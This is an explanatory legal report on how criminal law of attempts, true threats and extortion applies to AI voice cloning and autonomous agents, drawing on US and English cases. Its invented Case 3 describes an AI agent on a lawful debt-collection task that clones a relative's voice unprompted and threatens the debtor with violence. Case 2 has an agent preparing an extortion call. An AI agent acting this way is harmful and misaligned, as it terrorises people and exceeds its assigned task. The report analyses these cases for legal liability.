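# How the criminal law of attempts and threats applies to AI impersonation and autonomous agents

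## What does criminal law punish before any harm is done?

Criminal law deals mostly with harm that has already happened, such as a death, a house fire or the loss of someone's savings, but it also reaches people who have not yet harmed anyone. Someone who shoots to kill and misses commits attempted murder. Two people who agree to rob a bank can be guilty of conspiracy before they go near it, and a person who urges someone else to rob it can be guilty of solicitation. Lawyers call these inchoate offences, which are punishable even if the intended crime never happens. Threats and extortion are related offences. Extortion, which English law calls blackmail, means using a threat to demand money or another benefit. The police may have good reason to step in before anyone pays or gets hurt.

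Legislators and judges designed all these offences for human beings who form plans, take steps and speak for themselves. Two uses of AI differ from that model. The first is AI impersonation, a synthetic voice, image, video or text made to pass as a particular person, which can make an empty threat sound real. The second is the autonomous agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without approval of each step, so much of the work of a crime can continue while the person who wanted it does nothing. How well the older offences cover these uses depends partly on the jurisdiction. Each US state has its own criminal law, and Congress adds federal offences. England and Wales share a body of statutes and case law, and Germany has a national penal code.

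### Conduct and state of mind

Nearly every crime has two parts. The actus reus is the forbidden conduct, together with any circumstance or result the offence requires. The mens rea is the mental state the offence requires. A diner who leaves a restaurant in another man's coat has committed the actus reus of theft, but he is not guilty if he honestly believed the coat was his, because he lacked the mens rea. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers on criminal liability, attributes the mental requirement to the severity of punishment, since societies generally reserve imprisonment for people who acted deliberately.

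Criminal law grades mental states, and the best-known ranking is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Older statutes used words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no settled meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The drafters replaced these words with four defined mental states, ranked from most to least blameworthy, and left limited room for offences that require no mental state.

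| Mental state | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to do the act or bring about the result | A woman burns down her warehouse in order to kill the night watchman. |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain, wanted or not | She burns it for the insurance money, knowing that the watchman is locked inside. |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway | She burns it for the insurance money, aware that the watchman may be inside, and does not look. |
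| Negligence | The person misses a serious risk that a reasonable person would have seen | She stacks oily rags against a heater without a thought of fire, and the watchman dies in the blaze. |
| Strict liability | The prosecutor need prove no mental state | She stores more fuel than her licence allows, honestly believing that the drums are half empty. |

The *Model Penal Code* requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness where a statute is silent about the mental state, and proof of a more culpable state satisfies a requirement for a lesser one. These requirements apply to each element separately, so one offence can require purpose for the act and something less for a surrounding circumstance. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it unless he actually believes it is false, so he cannot defend himself by saying he took care not to find out.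 The Code mostly reserves strict liability for minor violations. The line between recklessness and negligence is especially important for AI agents, because a firm that runs one may know that such systems sometimes misbehave without knowing what its own is doing.

This ranking of mental states is widespread but not universal. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Model Penal Code's influence. Some states changed the labels. Pennsylvania's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, uses "intentionally" where the Code uses "purposely". Congress never adopted the scheme and chooses its wording statute by statute. According to Just Security, most ordinary federal offences require that the defendant acted "knowingly", and some regulatory offences require that he acted "willfully", which means he was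 also aware that the act was unlawful. English courts use a similar ranking without a code. The top two levels are closer together in England, because a jury there may find that a defendant intended a result if he foresaw it as virtually certain.

### Crimes with and without a result

Murder is a result offence, so there is no murder without a death, however hard the defendant tried to kill. Perjury and dangerous driving are conduct offences, so the act alone completes the crime. A witness who lies under oath is guilty even if no juror believes the lie, and a driver who takes a bend at a hundred miles an hour is guilty even if the road is empty.

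Whether a crime requires a result depends on how the offence is drafted, and Parliament has changed that requirement for some crimes. Before the Fraud Act 2006, the main English deception offences required the swindler to actually obtain something. Under the Act, a dishonest false statement is enough if the speaker intends to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss, even if the listener doesn't believe it. A scam caller can therefore commit fraud even if the victim hangs up without handing anything over, which would have prevented him from completing the old offences.

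Criminal law can punish people before they do harm through inchoate offences, such as attempt, and through conduct offences, which are complete without any harmful result. An inchoate offence always relates to another crime, so a charge of attempt must name the crime attempted. That crime can itself be a conduct offence. Burglary, in its usual form, is complete when someone enters a building intending to steal, even if they have taken nothing. If the police catch the burglar still forcing the window with a crowbar, he has attempted burglary. Prosecutors will usually prefer to charge a complete conduct offence where one fits, because an attempt charge invites argument about whether the defendant was still only preparing, and legal systems draw that line in different places.

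### Why failure is punishable, and why intent matters

Suppose two men each shoot at an enemy. One kills his target, and the other misses because his target bends down to tie a shoelace. On one view they deserve the same blame, because both made the same choice and did everything in their power to carry it out. Many people think instead that the killer has more to answer for because he caused a death. Legal systems have not fully settled the question. German law allows a judge to sentence an attempt more leniently than the completed crime, while English law generally sets the same maximum sentence for both and lets the judge take the lesser harm into account.

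Another argument for punishing attempts is that someone who has tried to kill may well try again, and a missed shot is poor evidence of a change of heart. Alone, this argument would justify far too much, including locking up people who have dangerous characters but have done nothing, which is one reason the law also requires an act. Some attempts are also so inept that they hardly show danger. The argument applies more clearly to a telephone extortionist, who loses only a few minutes when he fails with one family and can then call another.

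Punishing conduct before it causes harm also lets police intervene in time. If shooting were a crime only when the bullet struck, an officer who found a gunman taking aim would have no crime to arrest him for. The case for leaving most preparation unpunished is that the earlier an offence applies, the less certain anyone can be that harm would have followed, since people lose their nerve or change their minds. Punishing the first step would also give them little reason to stop before the second.

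Inchoate offences usually require intent, even when the completed crime does not, partly because no injury has occurred and much early conduct is ambiguous. An aunt might save a dozen clips of a young woman's voice out of affection, and only a criminal plan would make the same act sinister. The word "attempt" also implies intent, because to attempt something is to try to do it, and nobody tries to cause an accident. English law applies this requirement fairly strictly. An intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder if the victim dies, but attempted murder requires an intention to kill.

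If recklessness were enough for an attempt, every driver who overtook on a blind corner without causing a crash might be guilty of attempted manslaughter. Legislatures have generally made such dangerous conduct a separate offence, with penalties to match. Intent also matters for people less directly involved in a crime. Just Security explains that to convict someone of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting, US prosecutors typically have to show that the person meant the crime to succeed, not just that they knew it might happen. These rules protect many innocent people, but they assume that whoever takes the steps has intentions a court can examine, which is harder to assume of an AI agent.

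### What impersonation and agents can do

Cloning a voice takes a few seconds of recorded speech (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026, *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*). When Consumer Reports tested six cloning products in 2025, four let researchers copy a voice from public audio with no check on consent beyond a box to tick, according to Fortune's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played 1,290 listeners pairs of recordings, averaging about twelve seconds each, and asked whether the speaker was the same. Listeners matched a clone to the real speaker in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of one person. Most of the time they did not recognise the voice. A mother who gets a fake kidnapping call knows her daughter's voice far better, though she may be hearing it sob over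 a bad line. Asking people whether a voice is artificial does not help much either, since they were right about 60% of the time in a 2025 experiment that Sun and colleagues review. In simulated scam calls, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026, *Can You Tell It's AI?*) found accuracy of 37.5%, worse than guessing, although they had just 22 participants and used stock AI voices instead of clones.

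AI agents can act as well as talk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds the best train from Paris to London and then buys the ticket. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by how long their tasks would take a human expert. By that measure, the leading model at the start of 2026 could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November, the figure was about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Agents' judgment is still less reliable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the strongest available, some of its own work, none met the standard it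 expects of an employee. A phone scam is a much easier task. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a research system that combines a language model with a synthetic voice and a phone line. In controlled experiments, it extracted sensitive information from people without a human caller. Agents can also hire people for physical tasks through freelance sites or RentAHuman, a platform set up for that purpose, which Krook examines. Agents that can work for a long time but have uneven judgment are worrying when unsupervised, because they can go far wrong before anyone checks.

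### Three cases

This report tests the law on three invented cases, each a little further from that of an ordinary criminal. In all of them, the user is the person who sets the agent's task, the operator is the person or firm that runs the agent, and the developer is the firm that built the underlying model. One person or company can fill more than one role.

In Case 1, a man clones a young woman's voice and phones her mother himself, without using an autonomous agent. The mother hears what sounds like her daughter crying for help, and then the man comes on the line and says he will hurt the daughter unless he gets $10,000. The daughter is safe, and he has never been near her. The mother hangs up and pays nothing.

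Calls like this happen, and some succeed. In May 2026 a caller told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like her daughter in a panic. Arshad reports that Del Mastro followed instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before learning that her daughter had been at work the whole time. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of complaints about internet crime, puts reported losses to "distress" scams, in which criminals clone a loved one's voice, at more than $5 million. It also counts 1,764 extortion complaints that mention AI, about 2% of the extortion total, with losses of $2.9 million. That is under $1,700 a complaint, presumably because many complainants, like the mother in Case 1, refused to pay. The true numbers are probably higher, since victims cannot always tell that a voice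 was synthetic.

The legal question in Case 1 is whether the man has committed a complete crime or only attempted one, given that he had no hostage and got no money.

In Case 2, the same man doesn't call the mother himself. He instructs an autonomous agent to get $10,000 from her by using her daughter's voice, and leaves it to work. The agent gathers recordings of the daughter and drafts a script, but the provider, which operates the agent, notices and stops it before any call. The mother never learns that she was a target. The man's purpose is clear, but all he has done himself is type an instruction. The legal questions are whether the plan has gone far enough to be an attempt and whether the agent's steps count as his. The old rule of innocent agency covers crimes committed through a child or an unwitting messenger, but it was designed for human intermediaries.

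In Case 3, a firm gives an agent the lawful task of collecting a debt that a customer owes. Without being told to, the agent clones the voice of one of the debtor's relatives and uses it to send him a message threatening violence unless he pays. Nobody at the firm wanted a threat or knew about this one. Krook considers a similar scenario, in which an agent commits a crime while pursuing a legal objective set by a user, and sees a responsibility gap in it, meaning a harm for which no human meets the conditions of liability. A human who sent the debtor this message would probably face trial, but it is hard to find a person at the firm or the developer whose own conduct and state of mind amount to a crime.

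## When does an AI-generated message count as a criminal threat?

The debtor in Case 3 gets a message threatening violence in the voice of one of his relatives. In the United States, any prosecution over that message must be consistent with the First Amendment, which protects a great deal of angry and frightening speech but not true threats. A true threat is a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence. The Supreme Court developed the test for true threats in four main decisions, none of which involved AI. A threat made to get money can also be extortion, which has its own elements.

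### The line between a threat and protected speech

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out an eighteen-year-old's jury conviction for threatening the president. At a rally in Washington in 1966, Robert Watts had said he would refuse the draft, and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court considered the setting, the listeners' laughter and the condition Watts had attached, and called the remark political hyperbole.

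In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about men who had burned crosses, the Court gave the definition of a true threat that judges still use and allowed states to ban cross burning meant to intimidate. It also said that the speaker need not intend to carry out the threat, because bans on threats are partly meant to protect people from fear and the disruption it causes. So the man in Case 1 cannot defend himself by saying that he was never near the daughter.

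Neither decision settled what a speaker must know about the effect of his words. That question reached the Court in the case of Anthony Elonis, who posted violent verses on Facebook under the name Tone Dougie after his wife left him. He wrote about killing her, attacking a kindergarten class and slitting the throat of an FBI agent who had visited his home, and he often added that the lyrics were fictitious. Prosecutors charged him under 18 U.S.C. § 875(c), the federal law against threats sent across state lines. The trial judge told jurors, in effect, to convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts seriously. They convicted him on four of five counts, and he received a sentence of three years and eight months.

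In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction under Section 875(c), by a vote that SCOTUSblog's *Elonis v. United States* counts as 8–1. The statute does not mention a mental state, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts normally presume one and that it has to cover whatever makes the conduct wrongful, which here was the threatening nature of the message. Negligence about how readers would react is not enough. A sender has the required mental state if they want to threaten someone or know that the recipient will see the message as a threat. The Court did not decide whether recklessness is enough, and it did not address the First Amendment.

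The Supreme Court decided both questions eight years later. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado he had never met, making a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages were banal, some suggested that he was watching her, and a few told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking under a reasonable-person test, and the judge sentenced him to four and a half years. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two, as Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* (2023).

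Under Justice Kagan's majority opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person receiving it. To punish the author, a state must also show that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threatening violence.

The majority required some awareness because people who fear a mistaken prosecution withhold lawful speech. It set the standard at recklessness because a requirement of purpose or knowledge would make dangerous threats harder to prosecute while protecting little extra lawful speech. Public figures who sue for defamation have had to prove recklessness about the truth for more than half a century, and the majority saw no reason to give threats more protection than defamation.

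### How courts read the federal statute

*Counterman* sets a constitutional minimum. A legislature can require more, and Congress might have done so in § 875(c), which it passed in 1939. The statute covers anyone who "transmits in interstate or foreign commerce" a communication containing a threat to kidnap or injure someone, and carries a maximum sentence of five years.

Appeals courts have mostly adopted the minimum, recklessness, as the rule. Farhan Sheikh, a college student, posted on the app iFunny that he would slaughter doctors, patients and visitors at a Chicago abortion clinic on a date he named. He testified that he had only wanted to be popular on the app. In January 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Sheikh*, held that recklessness is now the standard under § 875(c), and cited similar decisions from the Second, Third, Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh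 Circuits.

That moves quickly from one question to another, since *Counterman* decided what the First Amendment allows in a state prosecution, not what Congress meant in 1939. The result still fits *Elonis*, which told judges to read into a silent statute only the mental state needed to separate wrongful from innocent conduct. Someone who realises that his words may terrify people and sends them anyway is hardly innocent. Some opinions keep the older wording. An unpublished Fifth Circuit decision from March 2026 describes the mental state as purpose or knowledge. The Second Circuit does the same in *United States v. Bedell* (available from Counsel Stack) and adds a footnote on *Counterman*. Neither passage rules out recklessness.

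The message itself must also pass an objective test. In *United States v. Anten* (available on FindLaw), the Ninth Circuit considered emails from a former FBI informant who had started signing himself "the Unabomber". It held that jurors must judge a threat as a reasonable person would, because the sender may be deluded and the recipient may be unusually nervous. The recipient's reaction is still evidence, but it is not decisive. The call in Case 1 would not become protected speech merely because the mother saw through the trick and hung up.

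### Fabricated images and invented speakers

In September 2023 a three-minute video about Jennifer Johnson, a Florida judge, appeared on TikTok. In it, according to The 19th (2025), an animated man in a mask follows a woman down a street, attacks her with a hatchet and then shoots her. A voiceover says "Judge Johnson, let's bury the hatchet", according to eWeek's *AI Deepfakes Create Terrifyingly Realistic Death Threats* (2025). The legal test is the same whether or not AI made the video, and the sources differ on whether it did. eWeek calls the video AI-generated, but the New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025) says its maker most likely used a character tool in the game Grand Theft Auto 5.

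Without the voiceover, the video could still be a threat. Section 875(c) covers any communication that contains a threat, and a wordless act such as burning a cross can convey one. But while "I will kill you" expresses an intention, an image of someone's corpse may express only hatred, a wish or bad taste, so jurors have to infer the intention from the context. Caitlin Roper, an Australian campaigner, received hundreds of violent posts in 2025, including videos in which she wore a dress she owns. The Star reports that some of the harassers also claimed to have used the chatbot Grok to research where to find her and her colleagues, at home and in local cafes. A picture of a woman's murder looks much more like a plan when the sender says he knows where to find her. A YouTube channel's collection of more than 40 realistic videos of women being shot would be harder to prosecute as threats, unless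 viewers could tell who the women were meant to be.

A lifelike video of the victim's death may frighten them more than a typed message would, but it is weaker evidence than it once was that its maker is serious. Making one used to take skill and patience, which suggested commitment. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the New York Times that a single profile photo is now enough to replicate a person.

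Many violent images of real people are satire, fiction or art, and a rule that treated them all as threats would cover a lot of harmless work. Justice Sotomayor raised a similar concern in her *Counterman* concurrence (reproduced on FindLaw). She thought recklessness was enough for a stalking case like Counterman's but too low a bar for threats in general. One of her examples was a high-school student who sends a classmate violent lyrics, and she warned that jurors are more likely to misread people on the fringes of society or from cultural minorities. Someone who makes a gory AI clip of a politician knows that a few viewers may see it as a threat. If that knowledge were enough for recklessness, he could be found reckless without having meant any harm.

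The best reply to Sotomayor's concern is that the clip must first be a threat to a reasonable viewer who knows the context, and most satire fails that test whatever its maker was thinking. The maker must also ignore a substantial risk that the clip will be taken as a threat. This protects a sketch posted to a comedy channel better than it protects the same sketch sent to its subject at midnight. Disclaimers and claims of artistic purpose do not rule out a conviction. The Third Circuit upheld Elonis's convictions on remand despite his disclaimers. In Florida, a jury convicted Daniel Julio Domínguez over a video he had presented as art, and he lost his appeal, according to GNVinfo's *Art or Domestic Terrorism?*. Sotomayor's concern is still reasonable, because a speaker who eventually wins has already been through an arrest and perhaps a trial.

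Speaking through an avatar does not automatically protect the person controlling it from a threats charge, although the avatar is part of the context. Federal prosecutors charged James Burger with three counts of threatening violence over statements he made through his avatar in a virtual church in the online game Roblox. The alleged target was a Christian music festival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fifth Circuit Struggles With Appeal in Roblox Threats Case* (2026). Burger argued that he was only playing a character, which the U.S. government disputes in its *Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment*. The trial judge agreed that the First Amendment protected him and dismissed the charges. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit sent the case back in *United States v. Burger* (2026), and a jury will now have to decide whether the statements were true threats, according to Bloomberg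 Law's *Roblox User's Virtual Threats Deserve Jury Trial, Court Says*.

It should matter even less that a synthetic speaker does not exist. *Elonis* gives the example of an anonymous letter reading "I'm going to kill you", which is a threat regardless of who wrote it or what the writer meant. A message in a cloned or invented voice conveys at least as much to the recipient as an anonymous letter.

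Using an innocent person's name doesn't help the sender either. In 2021 Jeziah Guagno, a Florida prisoner, mailed a letter threatening to murder a federal judge and the judge's wife, and tried to make it look like his cellmate's. WUFT (2024) reports that the FBI matched DNA in the saliva on the envelope to Guagno, who pleaded guilty and was sentenced to just over three years. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on whether a threat can express someone else's supposed intention. It would be odd if it could not, because the judge had just as much to fear and the cellmate became a second victim. A cloned voice makes this kind of framing easier and leaves no DNA to test.

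A message can be threatening even if the recipient knows it is synthetic. Nobody mistook the Johnson video for footage of a real attack, but it was still alarming because of what its maker might do next. This reasoning doesn't apply when the fake is the only source of fear. A woman who hears a cloned voice and recognises her brother's usual prank has the context she needs to dismiss it. The mother in Case 1, however, might realise that the crying is artificial and still worry about a stranger who has just named her daughter and promised to hurt her.

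Section 875(c) requires a transmission, so a man who generates a threatening video on his own computer and deletes it has not committed this offence. If he uses a cloud service, his prompt may cross state lines on its way to the model, but a prompt asking for a threatening script would normally read as a request for a text and not as a threat to anyone. Once he posts the result, the offence does not require the intended victim to see it. The workers at the Chicago clinic, for example, learned of Sheikh's posts from the police. In Case 2 the provider stops the agent before it makes any call, so the man has not made a threat, although he may have attempted a crime.

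A message can also report violence without threatening any. The Star describes a hoaxer who used simulated gunfire to suggest that a gunman was in a school car park in Washington state, which put the school into lockdown for 20 minutes. The sound conveyed that an attack was happening, but nobody declared an intention to carry one out. Prosecutors usually treat such calls as false reports or hoaxes.

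### Prosecutions so far

Federal courts routinely handle threats made by video or voicemail. In January 2026 a jury convicted Desiree Segari over a TikTok video urging people to shoot MAGA supporters on sight, and she received a 14-month sentence (U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida, *Sarasota Woman Found Guilty of Making Threats on TikTok*). The same month, the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the § 875(c) conviction of Isaac Nformangum, who had left a threatening voicemail at a senator's office. Prosecutions over AI-generated threats of violence are much harder to find. The closest recent examples involve threats made alongside sexual deepfakes.

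In two cases, AI was reportedly used to make sexual images, while the violent threats were apparently ordinary messages. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had distributed real and AI-generated explicit images and threatened several people, according to Meigs Independent Press' *Columbus man sentenced to 15 years for cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Alexander Strohmeyer, a former federal prosecutor in Tennessee, has not yet stood trial. His 12-count indictment includes § 875(c) charges and accuses him of threatening to murder three former superiors, according to Yona's *Former U.S. Assistant Attorney Indicted for Texting Threats to Former Bosses* (2026). The evidence includes screenshots of texts, one of which mentioned gangs that "would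 love to meet" the recipients' children. A separate state warrant alleges that he made a nude deepfake of a woman.

The shortage of cases does not mean that section 875(c) excludes AI-generated threats. Prosecutors do not need to prove how a defendant made his message, so some charges may not mention that the threat was made with AI. Prosecutors probably have more difficulty finding the sender than applying the statute.

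### Messages that nobody read

Elonis and Counterman both knew what they had written, and the dispute was over whether they understood its effect. A person who lets an agent write and send messages may not know the words. The government accepted in *Elonis* that someone who mails a sealed envelope without knowing its contents lacks the necessary mental state. Justice Thomas, who would have upheld the conviction, thought the same of a mailman who unknowingly delivers a threatening letter. But the user of an agent, unlike the mailman, chose the agent's goal and chose not to read what it sent.

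How much the user needed to know depends on what he asked for and what he had already seen. If he tells the agent to threaten his former girlfriend's life, he intends a threat even if he never sees the wording. If he tells it to do whatever it takes to scare a debtor, he has not asked for a threat of violence, but a jury could infer that he foresaw one. The evidence would be at least as strong against a user who had watched the agent threaten one person and then left it running.

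The case is harder when a user knows only that AI agents sometimes misbehave. *Counterman* requires him to be aware of a substantial risk that others will take his own communications as threats of violence, and a general unease about software falls short of that. A user who never thought about the danger is at most negligent, and *Elonis* rules out convicting him under § 875(c).

Whether a risk is "substantial" enough for recklessness is hard to judge when a system sends many messages. Suppose that one message in a million from a debt-collection agent contains a violent threat. A firm that sends ten million messages a year should expect to send about ten threats, and managers who know the rate can be almost certain that somebody will receive one. A court might find the risk trivial if it considers a single message, but substantial if it considers the whole operation. Considering the whole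 operation seems better where a cheap filter would have caught the threats, because recklessness also depends on whether the person had a good reason to take the risk. The Supreme Court has not resolved this question in its threat cases.

The parties in *Elonis* agreed that a defendant must know he is transmitting a communication, and the Sixth Circuit (2026) includes that requirement in its model jury instructions. The firm in Case 3 knows that its agent contacts debtors, but it does not know about this message. It is unsettled whether that general knowledge is enough and whether the agent's sending counts as the firm's own act.

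The message in Case 3 would probably pass the objective test. It threatens violence, it arrives in a voice the debtor trusts, and unlike Watts's remark, it attaches a condition that the debtor may well be unable to meet. But the prosecution fails to prove the required mental state, because on the facts given, nobody at the firm had noticed a particular risk of a threat. If the debtor complained, and a manager read the complaint but left the agent running as before, the manager would find it very hard to defend against a charge of recklessness over the next threat.

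### The English offences

England has two main offences for threats like these. Section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to send a message conveying a threat of death or serious harm. Serious harm includes rape, grievous bodily harm and serious financial loss. The sender must intend that someone who encounters the message will fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about whether they will. The older offence of threats to kill, in section 16 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, carries up to ten years, but recklessness is not enough, and the defendant must intend the other person to fear that the threat will be carried out.

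England has no First Amendment, but the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights affects how judges read these statutes. In 2010, Paul Chambers joked on Twitter that he would blow a snowbound airport "sky high", and magistrates convicted him under an earlier law against menacing messages. The High Court quashed the conviction in 2012 because ordinary readers would not have taken the tweet seriously. Similar reasoning could protect someone who sends a satirical deepfake, since section 181 requires the message to convey a threat.

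The 2023 Act deals more directly than § 875(c) with messages that somebody else wrote. A person "sends" a message if he causes its transmission, whether or not he created the content. That wording fits a user whose agent drafts and sends a threat on his instructions. The Act also exempts the provider of an internet service through which a message merely passes, which would protect an ordinary email company but probably not a firm using an agent to chase its own debts. But section 181 requires intent or recklessness at the time of sending, so an English prosecutor in Case 3 would also have to show that someone at the firm had seen the danger.

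## Is extortion a complete crime if the victim never pays?

The man in Case 1 asked for $10,000 and got nothing, but under most of the statutes a prosecutor would use, he had committed the full crime, not just an attempt, before the mother hung up. Legislators generally defined these offences by the demand or the lie, so the crime is complete even if the victim refuses to pay. The main exception is the Hobbs Act, a federal law against robbery and extortion that affect commerce. It defines extortion as actually obtaining property.

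| Offence | What completes it | Must the victim pay? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 875(a) | Sending a demand for a ransom or reward for the release of a kidnapped person | No | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. § 875(b) | Sending a threat to kidnap or injure someone, with intent to extort | No | 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. § 875(d) | Sending a threat to harm property or reputation, or to accuse someone of a crime, with intent to extort | No | 2 years |
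| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1343 | Using an interstate communication to carry out a scheme to get money or property by deception | No | 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution |
| Hobbs Act extortion, 18 U.S.C. § 1951 | Obtaining property through threats, with an effect on commerce | Yes, unless the charge is attempt | 20 years |
| Blackmail, Theft Act 1968, section 21 (England) | Making an unwarranted demand with menaces | No | 14 years |
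| Fraud by false representation, Fraud Act 2006, section 2 (England) | Making a dishonest false statement in order to gain or to cause loss | No | 10 years |

### The federal extortion statute

Section 875 contains the threats offence that prosecutors used against Elonis, 875(c), and three others aimed at people who want something in return. All four require a communication in interstate or foreign commerce, which covers any call that crosses a state or national border, according to the Justice Department's *Overview of Pertinent Provisions*. A call from Mexico to California therefore qualifies, but a local call may not, and the case then depends on state law, which varies. Florida makes it a crime to threaten someone in order to extort money, whether or not they pay. California defines extortion as obtaining property or some other benefit, so it treats a failed demand as attempted extortion.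 The *Model Penal Code* also requires the offender to obtain property.

Under the official text of § 875(b) on GovInfo, the defendant must send a communication containing a threat to kidnap someone or to injure another person, and must intend to extort money or another "thing of value". The recipient doesn't have to pay, or even believe the caller. The required intent to extort is a more demanding mental state than the one for a bare threat, where recklessness may be enough.

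Section 875(d) requires the same intent but covers threats to someone's property or reputation, and threats to accuse someone of a crime. Prosecutors use it for sexual blackmail. The Justice Department's *Citizen of Ghana arrested on extortion charge* describes one such charge, over a threat involving nude photographs of the victim as a minor. The maximum sentence is two years, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 875*. A caller who invents a kidnapping faces ten times the maximum for someone who threatens to publish a fake nude picture, although the picture could harm its victim for much longer. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to look for other charges in deepfake cases.

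Section 875(a), which covers ransom demands, does not mention an intent to extort, but the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Heller* (1978) that it requires one. Kidnappers in Venezuela were holding William Niehous, an American businessman. James Heller phoned Niehous's company five times, said he was in contact with the kidnappers and asked for $50,000 to get Niehous released. Heller knew nothing about where Niehous was. The court reversed his conviction because the indictment did not allege an intent to extort. It traced the offence to a 1934 statute that expressly required this intent, and concluded that Congress had dropped the words in 1939 because a ransom demand already implied them.

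The judges added that prosecutors could not have proved the intent anyway. Heller had offered his help and threatened nobody, and "non-threatening false pretenses, although despicable, are not extortionate". Likewise, a caller who plays a daughter's sobs in a cloned voice, then says he is her lawyer and needs bail money, has committed fraud but not extortion.

### A hostage who does not exist

Niehous had actually been kidnapped, so *Heller* does not settle whether § 875(a) covers a call like the one in Case 1. The words "any kidnapped person" suggest that someone must actually have been kidnapped. A prosecutor could answer that the statute covers any communication demanding a kidnapped person's release, and that the call made such a demand even though the kidnapping was imaginary. The narrower reading is safer because courts resolve serious ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's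 favour. Prosecutors rarely need to argue for the broader one, because § 875(b) carries the same maximum sentence.

The Sixth Circuit applied § 875(b) to an even emptier threat in *United States v. Cooper* (1975). Larry Cooper and two companions barricaded themselves in an apartment in Wooster, Ohio, and called WABC, a New York radio station, thirteen times. Cooper said they would kill a hostage called "Juez" unless the station gave him four hours of airtime, worth about $7,000, to explain his political views. All 28 of the town's police officers and at least 15 FBI agents worked on the case, and the station taped an interview for broadcast. There was no hostage, and the station cancelled the programme after the three came out.

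Cooper argued that he could not have threatened to injure a person who did not exist. The court called that reading hypertechnical and upheld his conviction. In its view the threat itself was the crime, so prosecutors had to prove that he intended to extort, but not that he intended to injure anyone or was able to. It also refused to let an extortionist escape by explaining later that he meant something other than what his words naturally conveyed.

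Case 1 is easier than *Cooper*, because the daughter exists and somebody could hurt her. The sentence "we have your daughter" is less clearly a threat on its own, because the caller claims that a kidnapping has already happened rather than threatening to commit one. Once he adds a demand for money, he implies that the daughter will suffer if her mother refuses, and the *Heller* court thought this implied threat made a ransom demand extortionate. The man in Case 1 made the threat explicit by saying he would hurt her.

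*Cooper* is a short opinion, and it binds federal trial judges only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Its reliance on the natural meaning of Cooper's words looks dated after *Elonis*, which ruled out convictions based on negligence. But *Elonis* does little to help a fake kidnapper, because his plan works only if the parent takes him seriously. Evidence that he intended to extort money will usually also show that he intended to frighten her.

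### How prosecutors have charged fake kidnappings

Criminals were making these calls long before they could clone a voice. The Justice Department's *Texas Woman Sentenced in Virtual Kidnapping Extortion Scheme* describes a scheme run from Mexico in which parents heard someone gasp "mom" or "dad." They often answered with their child's name, which the caller then used. Some parents stayed on the phone for hours while they drove between banks and money-transfer shops. One couple was sent to a school to collect their son, and when they did not find him there, they searched nearby dumpsters for his body.

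A grand jury in Houston indicted the alleged caller, Ismael Brito Ramirez, in 2018, while he was in a Mexican prison on an unrelated matter. The Justice Department's *Mexican National Charged in Fake Kidnapping Ransom Extortion Scheme* reports nearly 40 victims and about $28,000 in payments. Two victims were allegedly told that their daughters would lose their fingers. The charges included interstate extortionate communications and wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20 years. The extortion charge must fall under § 875(a) or (b), since the maximum under § 875(d) is only two years. The indictment shows how prosecutors read the statute but not whether a court would agree.

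Yanette Rodriguez Acosta of Houston, who helped Ramirez according to Courthouse News, was charged only with fraud and money laundering. In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017), an FBI official called her case the first federal prosecution for a virtual kidnapping. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering and was sentenced to 88 months in prison. Prosecutors in San Diego charged four alleged members of another ring with conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering, NBC San Diego reported. These charges suit people who collect the money but never speak to a victim. They also let prosecutors use the invented hostage as part of their case, whereas an extortion defendant could use it to contest the charge.

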